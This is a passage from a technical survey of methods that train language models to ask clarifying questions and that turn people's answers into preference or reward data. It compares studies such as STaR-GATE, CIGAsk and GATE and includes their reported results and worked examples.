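Suppose ten people type "suggest a dinner". Seven want the stew, and three are vegetarians who want the curry. If the model suggests the stew straight away, it satisfies seven people. If it first asks "Do you eat meat?", it can give all ten the right dish, so asking scores higher. Asking "Do you want an easy recipe?" doesn't separate the two groups, so the model would still suggest the stew to everyone and satisfy seven. Ties go to the direct answer, because the question would only add a turn. This is close to the value-of-information comparison in the previous section, with a penalty for asking just large enough to break ties.

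Real annotators could produce these labels, but Zhang and colleagues used simulated users instead. They started with factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which human annotators had already recorded different acceptable answers. Each answer stood for what one user wanted, and a language model given that answer responded to the clarifying question as that user. For each request, they sampled six clarifying questions, ranked them by score, and trained the policy directly on the resulting pairs.

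The trained models were tested on 1,960 questions, with GPT-4 playing the users. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the models' final answers matched the answers different users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, never asks | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitates example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then trains on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
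| Then trains on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn scores came from an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million ordinary comparisons. These scores improved one model by 2.4 points and barely changed the other two, while double-turn labels improved all three by 5 to 7 points.

However, the models in the last three rows all ask a question every time. So the comparison shows that a reward model trained on single turns is a poor guide to *which* question to ask. It doesn't test the original speculation that single-turn labels make models ask less often.

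The gains also extend to questions with only one right answer, where there is nothing to clarify. On these, Llama 2 scored 31.0 when trained to imitate example questions and 38.3 when trained with double-turn labels. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. But the improvement could also come from hints given by the simulated user. GPT-4 played the user with access to the target answer, and although the researchers discarded responses that contained the answer, the remaining responses could still point towards it.

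Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that could either ask or answer. The Llama 2 version learned a good deal about what to ask but very little about when to ask. It asked on 56% of requests and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked at random at the same overall rate. Its decisions matched human judgments of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice.

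Double-turn labels cover only one question ahead. CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by rewarding each reply for its effects on simulated future turns, according to Khebour and Krishnaswamy's *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026). Such a reward favors a question that takes one turn but prevents three rounds of corrections. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of reward combines task success, conversational efficiency and engagement, and that the work included open-ended writing tasks with real users.

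### STaR-GATE: learning from the best of ten conversations

In STaR-GATE, a method from Andukuri and colleagues, a model holds many practice conversations and then learns from the ones that went best, without anyone having to compare questions. The model in training, called the Questioner, is a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters. The Roleplayer, a larger model called Mixtral, answers its questions according to a written persona that the Questioner can't see. The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the persona and the task and writes an ideal reply without any conversation.

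The researchers paired everyday tasks, such as asking for a book recommendation, with personas written by GPT-4. This gave 25,500 pairs, 500 of which they kept for testing. They divided the remaining tasks and personas into two halves and alternated between them, so each round used different material from the round before. One round works as follows:

1. For each pair, the Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer, each lasting up to three turns.
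2. The program calculates how probable the original, untrained Questioner finds the ideal reply after reading each conversation, and keeps the conversation that makes it most probable.
3. The current Questioner reads the winning conversation and writes its own final reply.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the winning questions and these replies. The result is the Questioner for the next round.

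The score of a conversation s about task t is log P(g | t, s), the log probability of the ideal reply g given the task and the conversation. One example persona is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. The ideal advice for her on preparing for a job interview includes reviewing her latest research and checking her internet connection, since the interview will probably be online. A conversation that reveals her job and where she lives should make this advice more probable than one that stays general.

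As a side effect, the score also rewards questions that uncover Zara's hobbies and other personal details, because the ideal reply compares her preparation to sailing and surprise interview questions to mysterious letters she has been receiving. A real applicant might find it odd for an assistant to ask about her hobbies.

During fine-tuning, the researchers mask the Roleplayer's simulated answers from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The model therefore learns to produce the questions and the final reply, but not the answers. The answers still matter indirectly, because they determine which conversation wins and because the final reply responds to them. But the process doesn't meet the second aim set out at the start, which is to build a record of what people want.

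After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of test tasks, where 50% would mean no difference. GPT-4 also wrote the ideal replies that guided the training, so it had helped shape the replies it judged. In an exploratory run, Andukuri and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as Questioner, Roleplayer and Oracle. After one round, the trained model beat the original 65% of the time, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the Oracle. The ideal replies may therefore not need to come from a stronger model, though GPT-4 was still the judge.

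Several variations show which parts of the method matter. Training only on the questions, without the final replies, lowered the win rate with each round, because the model lost its ability to answer and kept asking. Including the model's own replies acts as a regulariser that keeps its way of replying close to what it was before. Training on GPT-4's ideal replies instead made the win rate drop at first and then settle at 50%. Those replies mention facts from the persona that never came up in the conversation, so the model learned to invent facts about the user.

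In another test, the trained model asked the questions but the original model wrote the replies. The win rate reached only 57% after two rounds and fell back to 50% after three. Much of the full method's improvement therefore came from learning to use the answers, not just from asking better questions.

The result also depended on which model was the Roleplayer. With a smaller Mistral model, the win rate was 65% after two rounds, and with Gemma it peaked at 62% after one. The training still helped with Roleplayers that the Questioner had not encountered before, but less. All the Roleplayers were language models given the same ten test personas.

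### Learning from the worst conversation too

STaR-GATE discards nine of the ten conversations, so the model never learns what bad questioning looks like. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) keeps both the best and the worst. It first fine-tunes the model on the best conversations, as STaR-GATE does, and then trains it on pairs of best and worst conversations to raise the probability of the best questions relative to the worst. It does the same separately for the final replies that follow from each conversation.

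TO-GATE won 83.2% of comparisons with the original model, while Dou and Liu's own run of STaR-GATE won 73.8%. Training on the pairs without the first stage won only 61.3%, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the automatically generated conversations. Removing the contrast between questions lowered the win rate by 5.7 points, and removing the separate treatment of replies lowered it by 2.1.

GPT-4 was again the judge, and its choices depended on the order of the replies. STaR-GATE won 82.0% of comparisons in one order and 65.7% when Dou and Liu swapped the replies. That 16-point gap is larger than the difference between the two methods. Dou and Liu averaged over both orders, which removes a simple preference for the first or second reply, but a judge this inconsistent is a weak substitute for asking the user.

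As training continued, the model's questions kept scoring higher, meaning that the conversations made the ideal reply increasingly probable. After a certain point, though, the win rate of the model's actual replies stopped rising steadily. A developer who watched only the question score would have thought that the assistant was still improving.

### Hiding information and rewarding its recovery

Developers can also create training examples by taking a full description of what the user wants and removing some of the details. They then know which details a good question should elicit.

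In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) did this with film tastes. They started from profiles that a language model had written from people's ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One profile lists action, adventure, fantasy and comedy, then war films and slapstick, then directors such as Steven Spielberg, and finally a limited interest in animated musical dramas. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted each profile's entries from general to specific and wrote a question for each entry.

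The program then removed the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each removal produced a training example, with the remaining profile as the input and the question that would restore the entry just removed as the target. In the example above, the model learns to ask about genres when the profile is empty, and about directors once it contains the genres and the person's sense of humour.

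After this training, Gemma asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it rebuilt with the full one. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated user was another copy of Gemma, trained on the same material to find answers in the profile. An ordinary Gemini model in this role left more questions unanswered and produced lower scores.

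This method rewards completeness, so the model learns to fill in the whole profile regardless of what the user needs. Someone who wants one film for tonight might be asked about special effects even if the answer would not change the recommendation. In the previous section's terms, this is closer to choosing questions by information gain than by value of information.

Pranav M R and colleagues also hide information, but they let the model discover for itself which questions recover it. They begin with a very detailed description of an image and have a language model split it into separate details, each with a weight for how much it should affect the result. They hide some of the details and rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, questions a simulated user and then writes a full description of the image. Its reward is the weighted share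 of the hidden details that it recovered:

reward = (sum of the weights of recovered details) / (sum of the weights of all hidden details)

Suppose the request is for a picture of a family having breakfast, and the hidden details, with invented weights, are the food (0.8), the kind of table (0.4) and the light (0.3). An assistant that finds out about the food and the light scores 1.1 / 1.5, or 0.73. The simulated users differ in how many questions they will tolerate, and the assistant doesn't know the limit, so it does best to ask about the most important details first. The weights made little difference, though, since scores that counted every detail equally correlated with the weighted ones at 0.985 or above.

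Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on people in a preregistered study. Seventy-six participants took part in 456 sessions, writing their own requests and deciding when to stop answering. With the trained assistant, participants produced images that matched a reference picture significantly better, and they answered fewer questions in less time. This is good evidence that what an assistant learns from simulated users can carry over to people. However, the participants had a target image to match, which made it easier to answer accurately than if they'd had only a vague idea of what they wanted.

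### Scoring each question as it comes

STaR-GATE scores a whole conversation, so a useless question can be kept because a good one came after it. Two methods from 2026 score each question separately.

Zhao and colleagues used their checklists of missing details for this. A language model reads every turn, decides whether the assistant has asked or answered, and checks which details the question covers. The rewards are fixed numbers:

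| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Last turn: answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last turn: is still asking | −2.0 |

In the chest pain case, asking only for the patient's age earns a reward of 0.8. Asking for age, medical history, onset and the details of the heart tracing earns 1.0. Asking about the patient's insurance earns −0.8. But a question that asked for all four missing details and ten irrelevant ones would still earn 1.0, because the reward has no term for length or effort.

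After this training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56.7%. When instructed to ask first, the untrained model obtained every missing detail in 50.3% of cases and reached 49.1% accuracy. The trained model also improved from 65.3% to 93.6% on medical questions with nothing missing, so its higher accuracy can't come only from asking better questions.

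The trained model also asked more often when it should have answered. On the small set of tasks for AI agents, it asked questions on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly (five of eight), down from 100%. The reward scheme may explain this, since it always penalizes an answer before the last turn. Zhao and colleagues had also removed details from the requests they used for this training, so the model had little chance to learn that some requests need no clarification.

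*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that deals with this problem by separating how to ask from when to ask. A typical request in the paper's main dataset is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", accompanied by a financial table with one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

The reward for how to ask compares two probabilities. A fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is when it can see the user's response to the question, and again when that response is blanked out:

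gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the response) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the response "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.10. Li and colleagues multiply this gain by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33. Expected information gain, described earlier, averages over the responses a user might give. This reward instead measures how much the user's actual response changes the probability of a known correct answer. The scoring copy of the model stays fixed because scores from the changing policy would drift during training.

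The reward for when to ask depends on whether the dataset marks the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. If it answers a clear request directly, it gets only the usual reward for a correct answer.

Before this stage, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example conversations that included clarifying questions, but the fine-tuned model never asked any. After reinforcement learning with both rewards, the version with 7 billion parameters asked a clarifying question for 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Its answer accuracy, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.581 to 0.795. Removing the first reward worsened the answers the model gave after asking a question, and removing the second made it miss many more ambiguous requests.

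Asking questions on 26% of clear requests is more of a burden than it sounds, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question for about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. GPT-4o simulates the user, so the experiment doesn't capture how tiring these questions could be for a person.

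Both methods need information that ordinary conversations lack. Zhao and colleagues' method needs a list of what is missing from each request, and Li and colleagues' method needs a correct answer and a label for ambiguity. A developer can get these for a financial table or a medical exam question. But a request like "suggest a dinner" has no single correct reply, and whether it is ambiguous depends on who typed it.

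### Asking too much and too little

The same model can ask both too rarely and too often, although these mistakes seem to need opposite corrections. Khebour and Krishnaswamy showed this with shopping conversations, where a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a shop with several jackets. The model receives a list of the objects the customer could mean. It can ask about one property at a time, such as the brand or the position on the rack, and a scripted customer always answers truthfully. The model gains 1 point for naming the right object, loses 1 for naming the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks.

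The test set has 2,483 episodes, and in 1,701 of them only one object fits, so no question is necessary. An untrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters asked a question in 51.9% of those episodes and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous episodes. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking.

The first figure should be interpreted with care. Most of the model's questions were offers to put an item in the cart or help with something else, and only a handful asked which object the customer meant. Its instructions described it only as a shopping assistant and didn't mention that it had to identify an object. The model habitually ended its turns with a question, largely regardless of whether anything was unclear, so counting question marks would have been a misleading measure of how well it clarifies.

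Failing to ask also loses more points than asking unnecessarily. If two jackets are equally likely, a guess earns 0 on average, while one question followed by the right answer earns 0.9, so failing to ask loses 0.9 points. An unnecessary question loses only 0.1. Under these rules, a model should ask whenever it has serious doubt. A developer who thinks users mind questions more than this would set a larger penalty for each question and get a model that asks less often.

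Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared several training methods. In the supervised version, the model imitates an ideal questioner that knows the right object and always asks about the property that best narrows the list. This model earned 0.938 points and asked exactly the right number of questions in 98% of episodes. They then trained that model further with two existing reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, and both made it worse, especially in episodes that needed more than one question. The table shows how often each method named the right object after the right number of questions.

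| Training | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| Supervised, then ArCHer | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| Supervised, then BACE | 85.3% | 56.2% |

GRPO compares several complete conversations about the same request and gives every part of a conversation the same credit. If a conversation contains one useful question and one redundant question, GRPO therefore rewards or punishes both equally. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model largely stopped asking second questions partway through training. ArCHer instead estimates the value of each turn. When its models asked the wrong number of questions in longer episodes, they had mostly answered too early, usually by one question. Long conversations were also rare in the reinforcement learning data, where only 162 of 11,082 real training episodes needed exactly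 three questions. The supervised stage had included thousands of additional synthetic ones.

BACE, the researchers' own method, leaves the supervised model unchanged. That model drafts both a question and an answer at every turn, and reinforcement learning trains only a small component that chooses between them. The component also receives a list of the objects that remain possible. BACE earned 0.940 points, practically the same as supervised training. Its lead in the last column is about four episodes out of 48. More than 99% of the component's decisions followed the simple rule of asking as long as more than one object remained on the list.

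That rule works because the shop supplies a list of the objects a request could mean. An unambiguous episode lists only one object, so the model can tell from the length of the list whether to ask. An assistant asked to "suggest a dinner" has no list of everything the request could mean. The scripted customer also never gives a vague or mistaken answer, as a real user might.

These results don't settle whether supervised or reinforcement training is better. Supervised training alone produced a model that never asked in Li and colleagues' experiments, but a nearly perfect one in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's. One likely reason is the quality of the examples. Khebour and Krishnaswamy could calculate the best move at every turn, and they added synthetic episodes until those needing zero, one, two or three questions were equally common. Zhao and colleagues found that imitating good conversations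 made their model better at asking but worse at other tasks, including health questions. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the outcome, which is easier to obtain than a perfect demonstration, but training then has to credit that score to the particular question that led to it.

None of these methods used real people to answer the model's questions during training, and few were later tested with people.

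| Method | What training rewards | Who answers in training | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-turn labels | Questions after which more users get the answer they wanted | A language model that knows the wanted answer | No |
| STaR-GATE | The conversation that makes an ideal reply most probable | A language model with a persona | No |
| TO-GATE | The best conversation over the worst | A language model with a persona | No |
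| Profile recovery | Imitating the question that restores a removed entry | Nobody; the answers come from the written profile | No |
| CollabLLM | Good effects on later turns | A simulated user | Yes, on writing tasks |
| Hidden image details | The share of hidden details recovered | A language model with the full description | Yes, 76 people |
| AskBench training | Questions about missing details, then a correct answer | A language model with the checklist | No |
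| CIGAsk | Responses that make the correct answer more probable, and asking only when the request is ambiguous | GPT-4o, told the user's intent | Not in the main tests |
| BACE | The right object, less a cost for each question | A script | No |

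## Can the answers be used as training data?

The methods in the previous section train a model to ask questions but make little lasting use of people's answers. STaR-GATE masks the answers during fine-tuning. A developer could instead keep the transcripts and train a reward model on them. Experiments with real people show that answers to a model's questions can predict the same person's later judgments. There is much less evidence that the answers make good training data for a model that serves everyone.

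### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested model-written questions on 388 people. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 writes questions that take the person's earlier answers into account, then reads the whole transcript and predicts the person's judgments on new cases.

Each participant described either which online articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. After five minutes, they judged test cases themselves, either 16 articles, 28 situations involving stolen bread, or 54 email addresses. The table shows how many people tried each method.

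| What participants did for five minutes | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered open-ended questions from GPT-4 | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Answered yes/no questions from GPT-4 | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Judged examples that GPT-4 made up | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrote a description of their preferences | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labelled real articles picked at random | 30 | – | – |
| Labelled real articles picked for variety | 31 | – | – |

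GPT-4 gave a probability for each test case. If it gave an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues recalculated the average gain in this score after each minute and measured the area under the resulting curve, so earlier gains count for more. Suppose two methods both raise the score by 0.10 over five minutes. A method that climbs steadily for the first minute and then stays level has an area of 0.45, while one that climbs steadily for all five minutes has an area of 0.25.

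On this measure, open-ended questions about articles did better than both written descriptions and labelled articles. Open-ended questions also did better than written descriptions on email addresses and matched them on stealing bread. The study found significant advantages for GPT-4's questions only on articles and email addresses.

The email result is less impressive than it sounds because the written descriptions used for comparison made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. Only the examples that GPT-4 made up predicted email preferences significantly better than no information. The advantage of asking questions was also largely speed. After the full five minutes, the questions still generally gave better predictions, but not always significantly better, and the gains had levelled off.

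It is not clear which kind of question works best. An earlier version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) singled out yes/no questions because they improved on written descriptions for all three subjects. The published version drops that claim and emphasises open-ended questions.

Participants also rated how mentally demanding their task was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less. Yes/no questions and made-up examples were the least demanding.

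GPT-4 was not trained on any of this data. It read both the transcript and the labelled articles in its prompt, which may have put the labels at a disadvantage, because developers normally fit a model to labels. In the OPEN study described earlier, a fitted statistical model made better use of people's comparisons than GPT-4 did when it read them. GATE therefore shows that GPT-4 learns more from five minutes of answers about articles than from five minutes of labels, but a reward model trained on the same records might not.

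### When people contradict their own answers

A transcript is useful as training data only if people later choose as they said they would. One participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later contradicted this rule by accepting "user@domain.edu" as valid. Another participant said that an address doesn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted the same address, which has one. This choice is compatible with the earlier answer, since a full stop can be optional.

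The same transcript can produce different labels depending on the model that interprets it, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of model can make such problems worse. When they replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o for the predictions, GPT-4o wrongly predicted from the answer about the full stop that the participant would reject the address, while GPT-4 correctly predicted that they would accept it. With GPT-4o, open-ended questions still did significantly better than the alternatives on articles but fell behind on email addresses.

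People also overestimated how well they had described their preferences. Those who wrote a description of their taste in articles rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For descriptions of their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Asking raters whether their answers are complete would therefore be a poor check, at least before they have judged some real cases.

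The questions might also change what people want. To check, the researchers compared the judgments of people who had answered GPT-4's questions with those of people who had only written a description. Roughly the same share of each group said yes to each test case, so the researchers saw no sign of a shift. But the comparison could miss changes that cancel out, such as one person becoming stricter about stealing bread and another more lenient. The groups were also small, with about 30 people who wrote descriptions and 90 who answered questions, so a difference of ten percentage points on a single case could easily be chance.

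The researchers also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4, which answered according to short personas, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons. The methods that worked well with these simulated people generally also worked well with real ones for preferences about articles and email addresses, but not for moral views on stealing bread. A developer who tested questions about moral preferences only on personas could therefore choose the wrong kind of question.

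### Having a judge model label replies

The simplest way to turn a transcript into ordinary preference data is to let a language model answer on the person's behalf:

1. A rater answers the questions, and the developer saves the transcript.
2. The developer collects pairs of replies to many different requests.
3. A judge model reads the transcript with each pair and estimates the probability that this rater would prefer the first reply.
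4. The developer fits a reward model to these estimates as if they were the rater's own choices.

GATE already carries out the third step for single articles. The developer should keep the probabilities instead of converting them into firm choices, since a judge that is 55% sure gives much weaker evidence than one that is 99% sure. It would also help to have the rater label some of the pairs, to check how often the judge is right.

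This method can produce a large dataset from a short conversation, which makes it easy to overstate how much the developer has learned. Suppose a rater answers ten yes/no questions, and a judge uses the answers to label 200 pairs. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a judge that always gives the same labels for the same transcript can produce at most 1,024 different sets of labels. The labels therefore carry at most 10 bits of information about the rater beyond what the judge already assumed, and labeling 20,000 pairs would not raise that limit.

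The real amount is usually lower. In the earlier short-or-long example, an answer with a 10% error rate provided 0.36 bits, so ten unrelated questions of that quality would provide 3.6 bits. Open-ended answers can carry more than one bit each, but the judge still can't extract more about the person than the transcript contains.

The errors in the labels are also correlated, because one wrong answer can make many labels wrong. Suppose each of the ten answers determines 20 labels, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the judge makes no mistakes of its own. On average, 20 of the 200 labels will be wrong. If the label errors were independent, the chance of 40 or more wrong labels would be below one in 10,000. Here it is 26%, the chance that at least two of the ten answers are wrong.

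Scattered errors partly cancel out in training, but 20 errors in the same direction look like a real preference. If a meat-eater accidentally says they don't eat meat, the judge will pick the vegetarian dish in every relevant pair, and the reward model will learn a consistent taste that the rater doesn't have.

In this example, the 200 labels are only as precise as ten independent ones. A developer who counts them as 200 will calculate margins of error that are too small by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). Limiting the total weight of each person's labels according to how many answers they gave would be safer. The developer should also test the reward model on people whose transcripts were not in its training data. If the test pairs come from the same transcripts as the training pairs, the model can score well by repeating mistakes that both sets of labels share.

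The 200 labels can still be useful because they also reflect the judge's general knowledge, such as which dishes contain meat. To measure the rater's contribution, the developer can have the judge label the same pairs without the transcript. If 180 labels stay the same, the rater's answers changed only 20, and the other 180 mostly train the reward model to predict what the judge would have said for any rater. Ten answers from each of 20 people would give the developer up to 200 bits about what people want, compared with at most 10 from one person.

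### Turning answers into weights

A developer can skip the invented labels and use the answers to adjust a reward model directly. This is practical if the model describes each person with only a few numbers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents such a model, called PReF, which calculates person i's reward for reply y to request x as a weighted sum:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

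Each φ is a base score that everyone shares, and each λ is the weight this person gives it. A neural network learns the base scores from a dataset in which several people judge replies to each request. For a new person, the developer needs to estimate only the J weights, not a new reward model.

The dinner example shows why this helps. Suppose each dish gets a base score of 1 or 0 for being quick and another for being meat-free. The curry scores 1 on both, the stew scores 0 on both, the twenty-minute steak scores 1 only for being quick, and the slow vegetable lasagne scores 1 only for being meat-free. The weights in this table are invented, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the percentages.

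| Person | Weight on quick | Weight on meat-free | Picks curry over stew | Picks steak over lasagne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-eater in a hurry | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Vegetarian | 1 | 5 | 99.8% | 2% |

When someone picks the curry, the developer can hardly tell which of these two people they are. If the person says they don't eat meat, the developer can raise the weight on meat-free dishes, which changes the prediction for every pair where only one dish contains meat.

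There are two difficulties. First, a neural network produces the base scores, so they may not measure anything people have a name for, and a developer who doesn't know what a score measures can't connect "I don't eat meat" to it. Second, an answer shows the direction of a preference more clearly than its strength, and people's own rankings seemed to have the same weakness in the OPEN study. It may therefore be better to combine what people say with some choices they make.

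### Letting people correct the model's conclusions

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this combination on people. Its system learns from choices and also shows people its conclusions so that they can correct them.

To name the qualities that distinguish the options, a language model first looks at 100 pairs of options, such as films, and writes five reasons for choosing each option. It condenses these reasons into ten qualities, including emotional depth, action intensity and humour. The language model then compares films on each quality, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. A regression links each quality to the film's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its description. The system can then describe the difference between two films with ten numbers, one for each quality, instead of 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

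Participants made 20 choices, either between films or between ways of handling a moral dilemma. One group only made choices. For the other two groups, the system followed each choice with three statements about what the choice seemed to show, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One of these groups could confirm or remove each statement, while the other could change it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

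Suppose someone picks a war film over a light comedy because the war film has emotional depth. The system may instead infer that they love action. They can remove the statement about action, whereas an ordinary record of the choice would leave that explanation possible.

The system then looks for the weights θ that minimise this sum:

errors on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry measure of how badly the weights explain the choices. The second discourages extreme weights. In the third, θ̄ holds the weights that the person's corrections suggest, and μ sets how strongly to trust them. With μ at zero, the system ignores the corrections. (Here λ is a fixed setting, not a personal weight as in PReF.)

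450 people completed the dilemma study and 449 the film study. The researchers predicted each choice from the same person's other choices. The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to accuracy, compared with using the same ten qualities and choices without the corrections. The researchers ran the experiment with one set of values for μ and the other settings. They later searched for better values, testing them on participants whose data had not been used to select them.

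| Feedback | Dilemmas, original settings | Dilemmas, improved settings | Films, original settings | Films, improved settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +1.8 | +4.5 | +0.1 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Choose a level | +1.1 (not significant) | +2.3 | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.6 |

The largest gain was 4.5 points, or about one more choice right out of 20. The corrections seem to contain information that choices alone miss, but a developer has to work out how much to trust them, and the best setting differed between dilemmas and films. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people for each new subject. The simulation overstated the method's benefit. With the original settings, choosing a level added 5.7 points on dilemmas with simulated participants but only 1.1 with people.

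Participants preferred summaries of their tastes that used their corrections, even where the corrections didn't improve accuracy. This was clearest for films in the confirm-or-remove group, where accuracy didn't rise. People may like a summary that repeats what they have just told the system. Developers should therefore test corrected summaries on new choices rather than rely on raters' approval.

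Using the ten qualities made a bigger difference than the corrections, at least when measured against a weak alternative. In the group that only made choices, accuracy was 8.1 points higher on dilemmas and 6.8 higher on films with the qualities than with the embedding reduced to ten random combinations of its numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the ten directions in which the options vary most, did about as well as the qualities on films and only somewhat worse on dilemmas. The main benefit of naming the qualities may be that people can correct them.

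Chatbot replies may be harder to describe this way. The researchers also had a language model find 15 qualities for replies, such as conciseness, structure and practicality, but they didn't test these with people. The qualities captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The results for films therefore can't be assumed to apply to the replies that developers train on. The qualities might still predict preferences well, because replies differ in many ways that raters don't care about, including their topics.

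### Turning answers into rules

A developer can also turn answers into a rubric, a set of written rules that a program or a judge model applies to new replies. The rules are easy to inspect and can be applied to any number of replies without asking the rater again, but it is hard to write a rule that measures what the rater meant.

In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied this with AttriFy, a system that turns descriptions such as "well argued" into short computer programs that score essays. To decide whether a description is clear enough, the system has a language model write ten interpretations of it, then measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, it asks a clarifying question. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a scoring program and then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it proposes a program and invites the person to add something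 or start a new topic. People can accept, reject or refine each proposal.

In an earlier study with 62 people, this measure broadly matched human judgments of how open a description was, with a correlation of 0.74. Later, 32 people used both the full AttriFy system and an ordinary chatbot that could write the same kind of program, spending 15 minutes with each. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. They accepted an average of 7.8 programs with AttriFy and 10.2 with the chatbot, but fewer of AttriFy's programs were near-duplicates.

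The programs were often crude. Holter and colleagues ran them on 200 essays and found that 63% relied on fixed lists of words and another 26% on simple statistics about the text. They also found that 38% of the programs gave over half the essays a score of zero. Yet participants had accepted 88% of AttriFy's proposals and 91% of the chatbot's. A rater who sees a sensible description may not notice if a program called "creativity" only counts certain words.

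More answers didn't reliably make a description clearer either. The openness score rose after 46% of answers and fell after 48%. One participant started with "strong reasoning" and then added requirements for empirical evidence, credible sources and the integration of findings. Each addition made the goal more detailed but also gave the system more to interpret, and the openness score rose from 39 to 62. Another participant complained of AttriFy's "fundamental absence of taste" when it kept asking how to tell that an essay was good.

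A judge model could apply rules written in ordinary language instead of fixed word lists, but the results would then depend on how it interprets words like "credible". Either way, a rule that measures a quality doesn't show how much someone values it, a problem Holter and colleagues deliberately left out of their study. A developer would still need to collect choices or ask further questions to decide whether a creative but disorganised essay should rank above a tidy but dull one.

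Before using rules for training, a developer could have raters score a sample of replies by hand and compare their scores with the program's. This would reveal if the program gives nearly every reply a zero, a fault that raters can easily miss if they read only its description.

### Are answers worth more than comparisons?

The standard set in the first section was to train reward models on answers and on comparisons that took raters the same amount of time. GATE and *From Weights to Words* each meet part of that standard.

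GATE gave each participant five minutes to answer questions or label examples. When the task was to predict which articles a participant would like, answers to open-ended questions worked better than labelled examples. But GATE didn't update any model's weights, and participants labelled articles one at a time instead of comparing replies. It also used each person's answers to predict only that person's judgments, so it can't show whether the answers would help a model serve someone new.

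*From Weights to Words* fit a small model to each person's choices and corrections. Every group made 20 choices, but some participants also reviewed 60 statements, and they might have used that time to make more choices. The study gives some reason to think more choices would have helped, because the corrections improved predictions most after only a few choices and added less as people made more. The models also worked from fixed embeddings, and the researchers didn't use these models to train a chatbot.

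The answers may therefore be most useful when a developer can get only a little information from each person. If the same rater has already made hundreds of choices, corrections might add almost nothing. Neither study measured how many choices it takes to reach that point for chatbot replies.

### From one person to everyone

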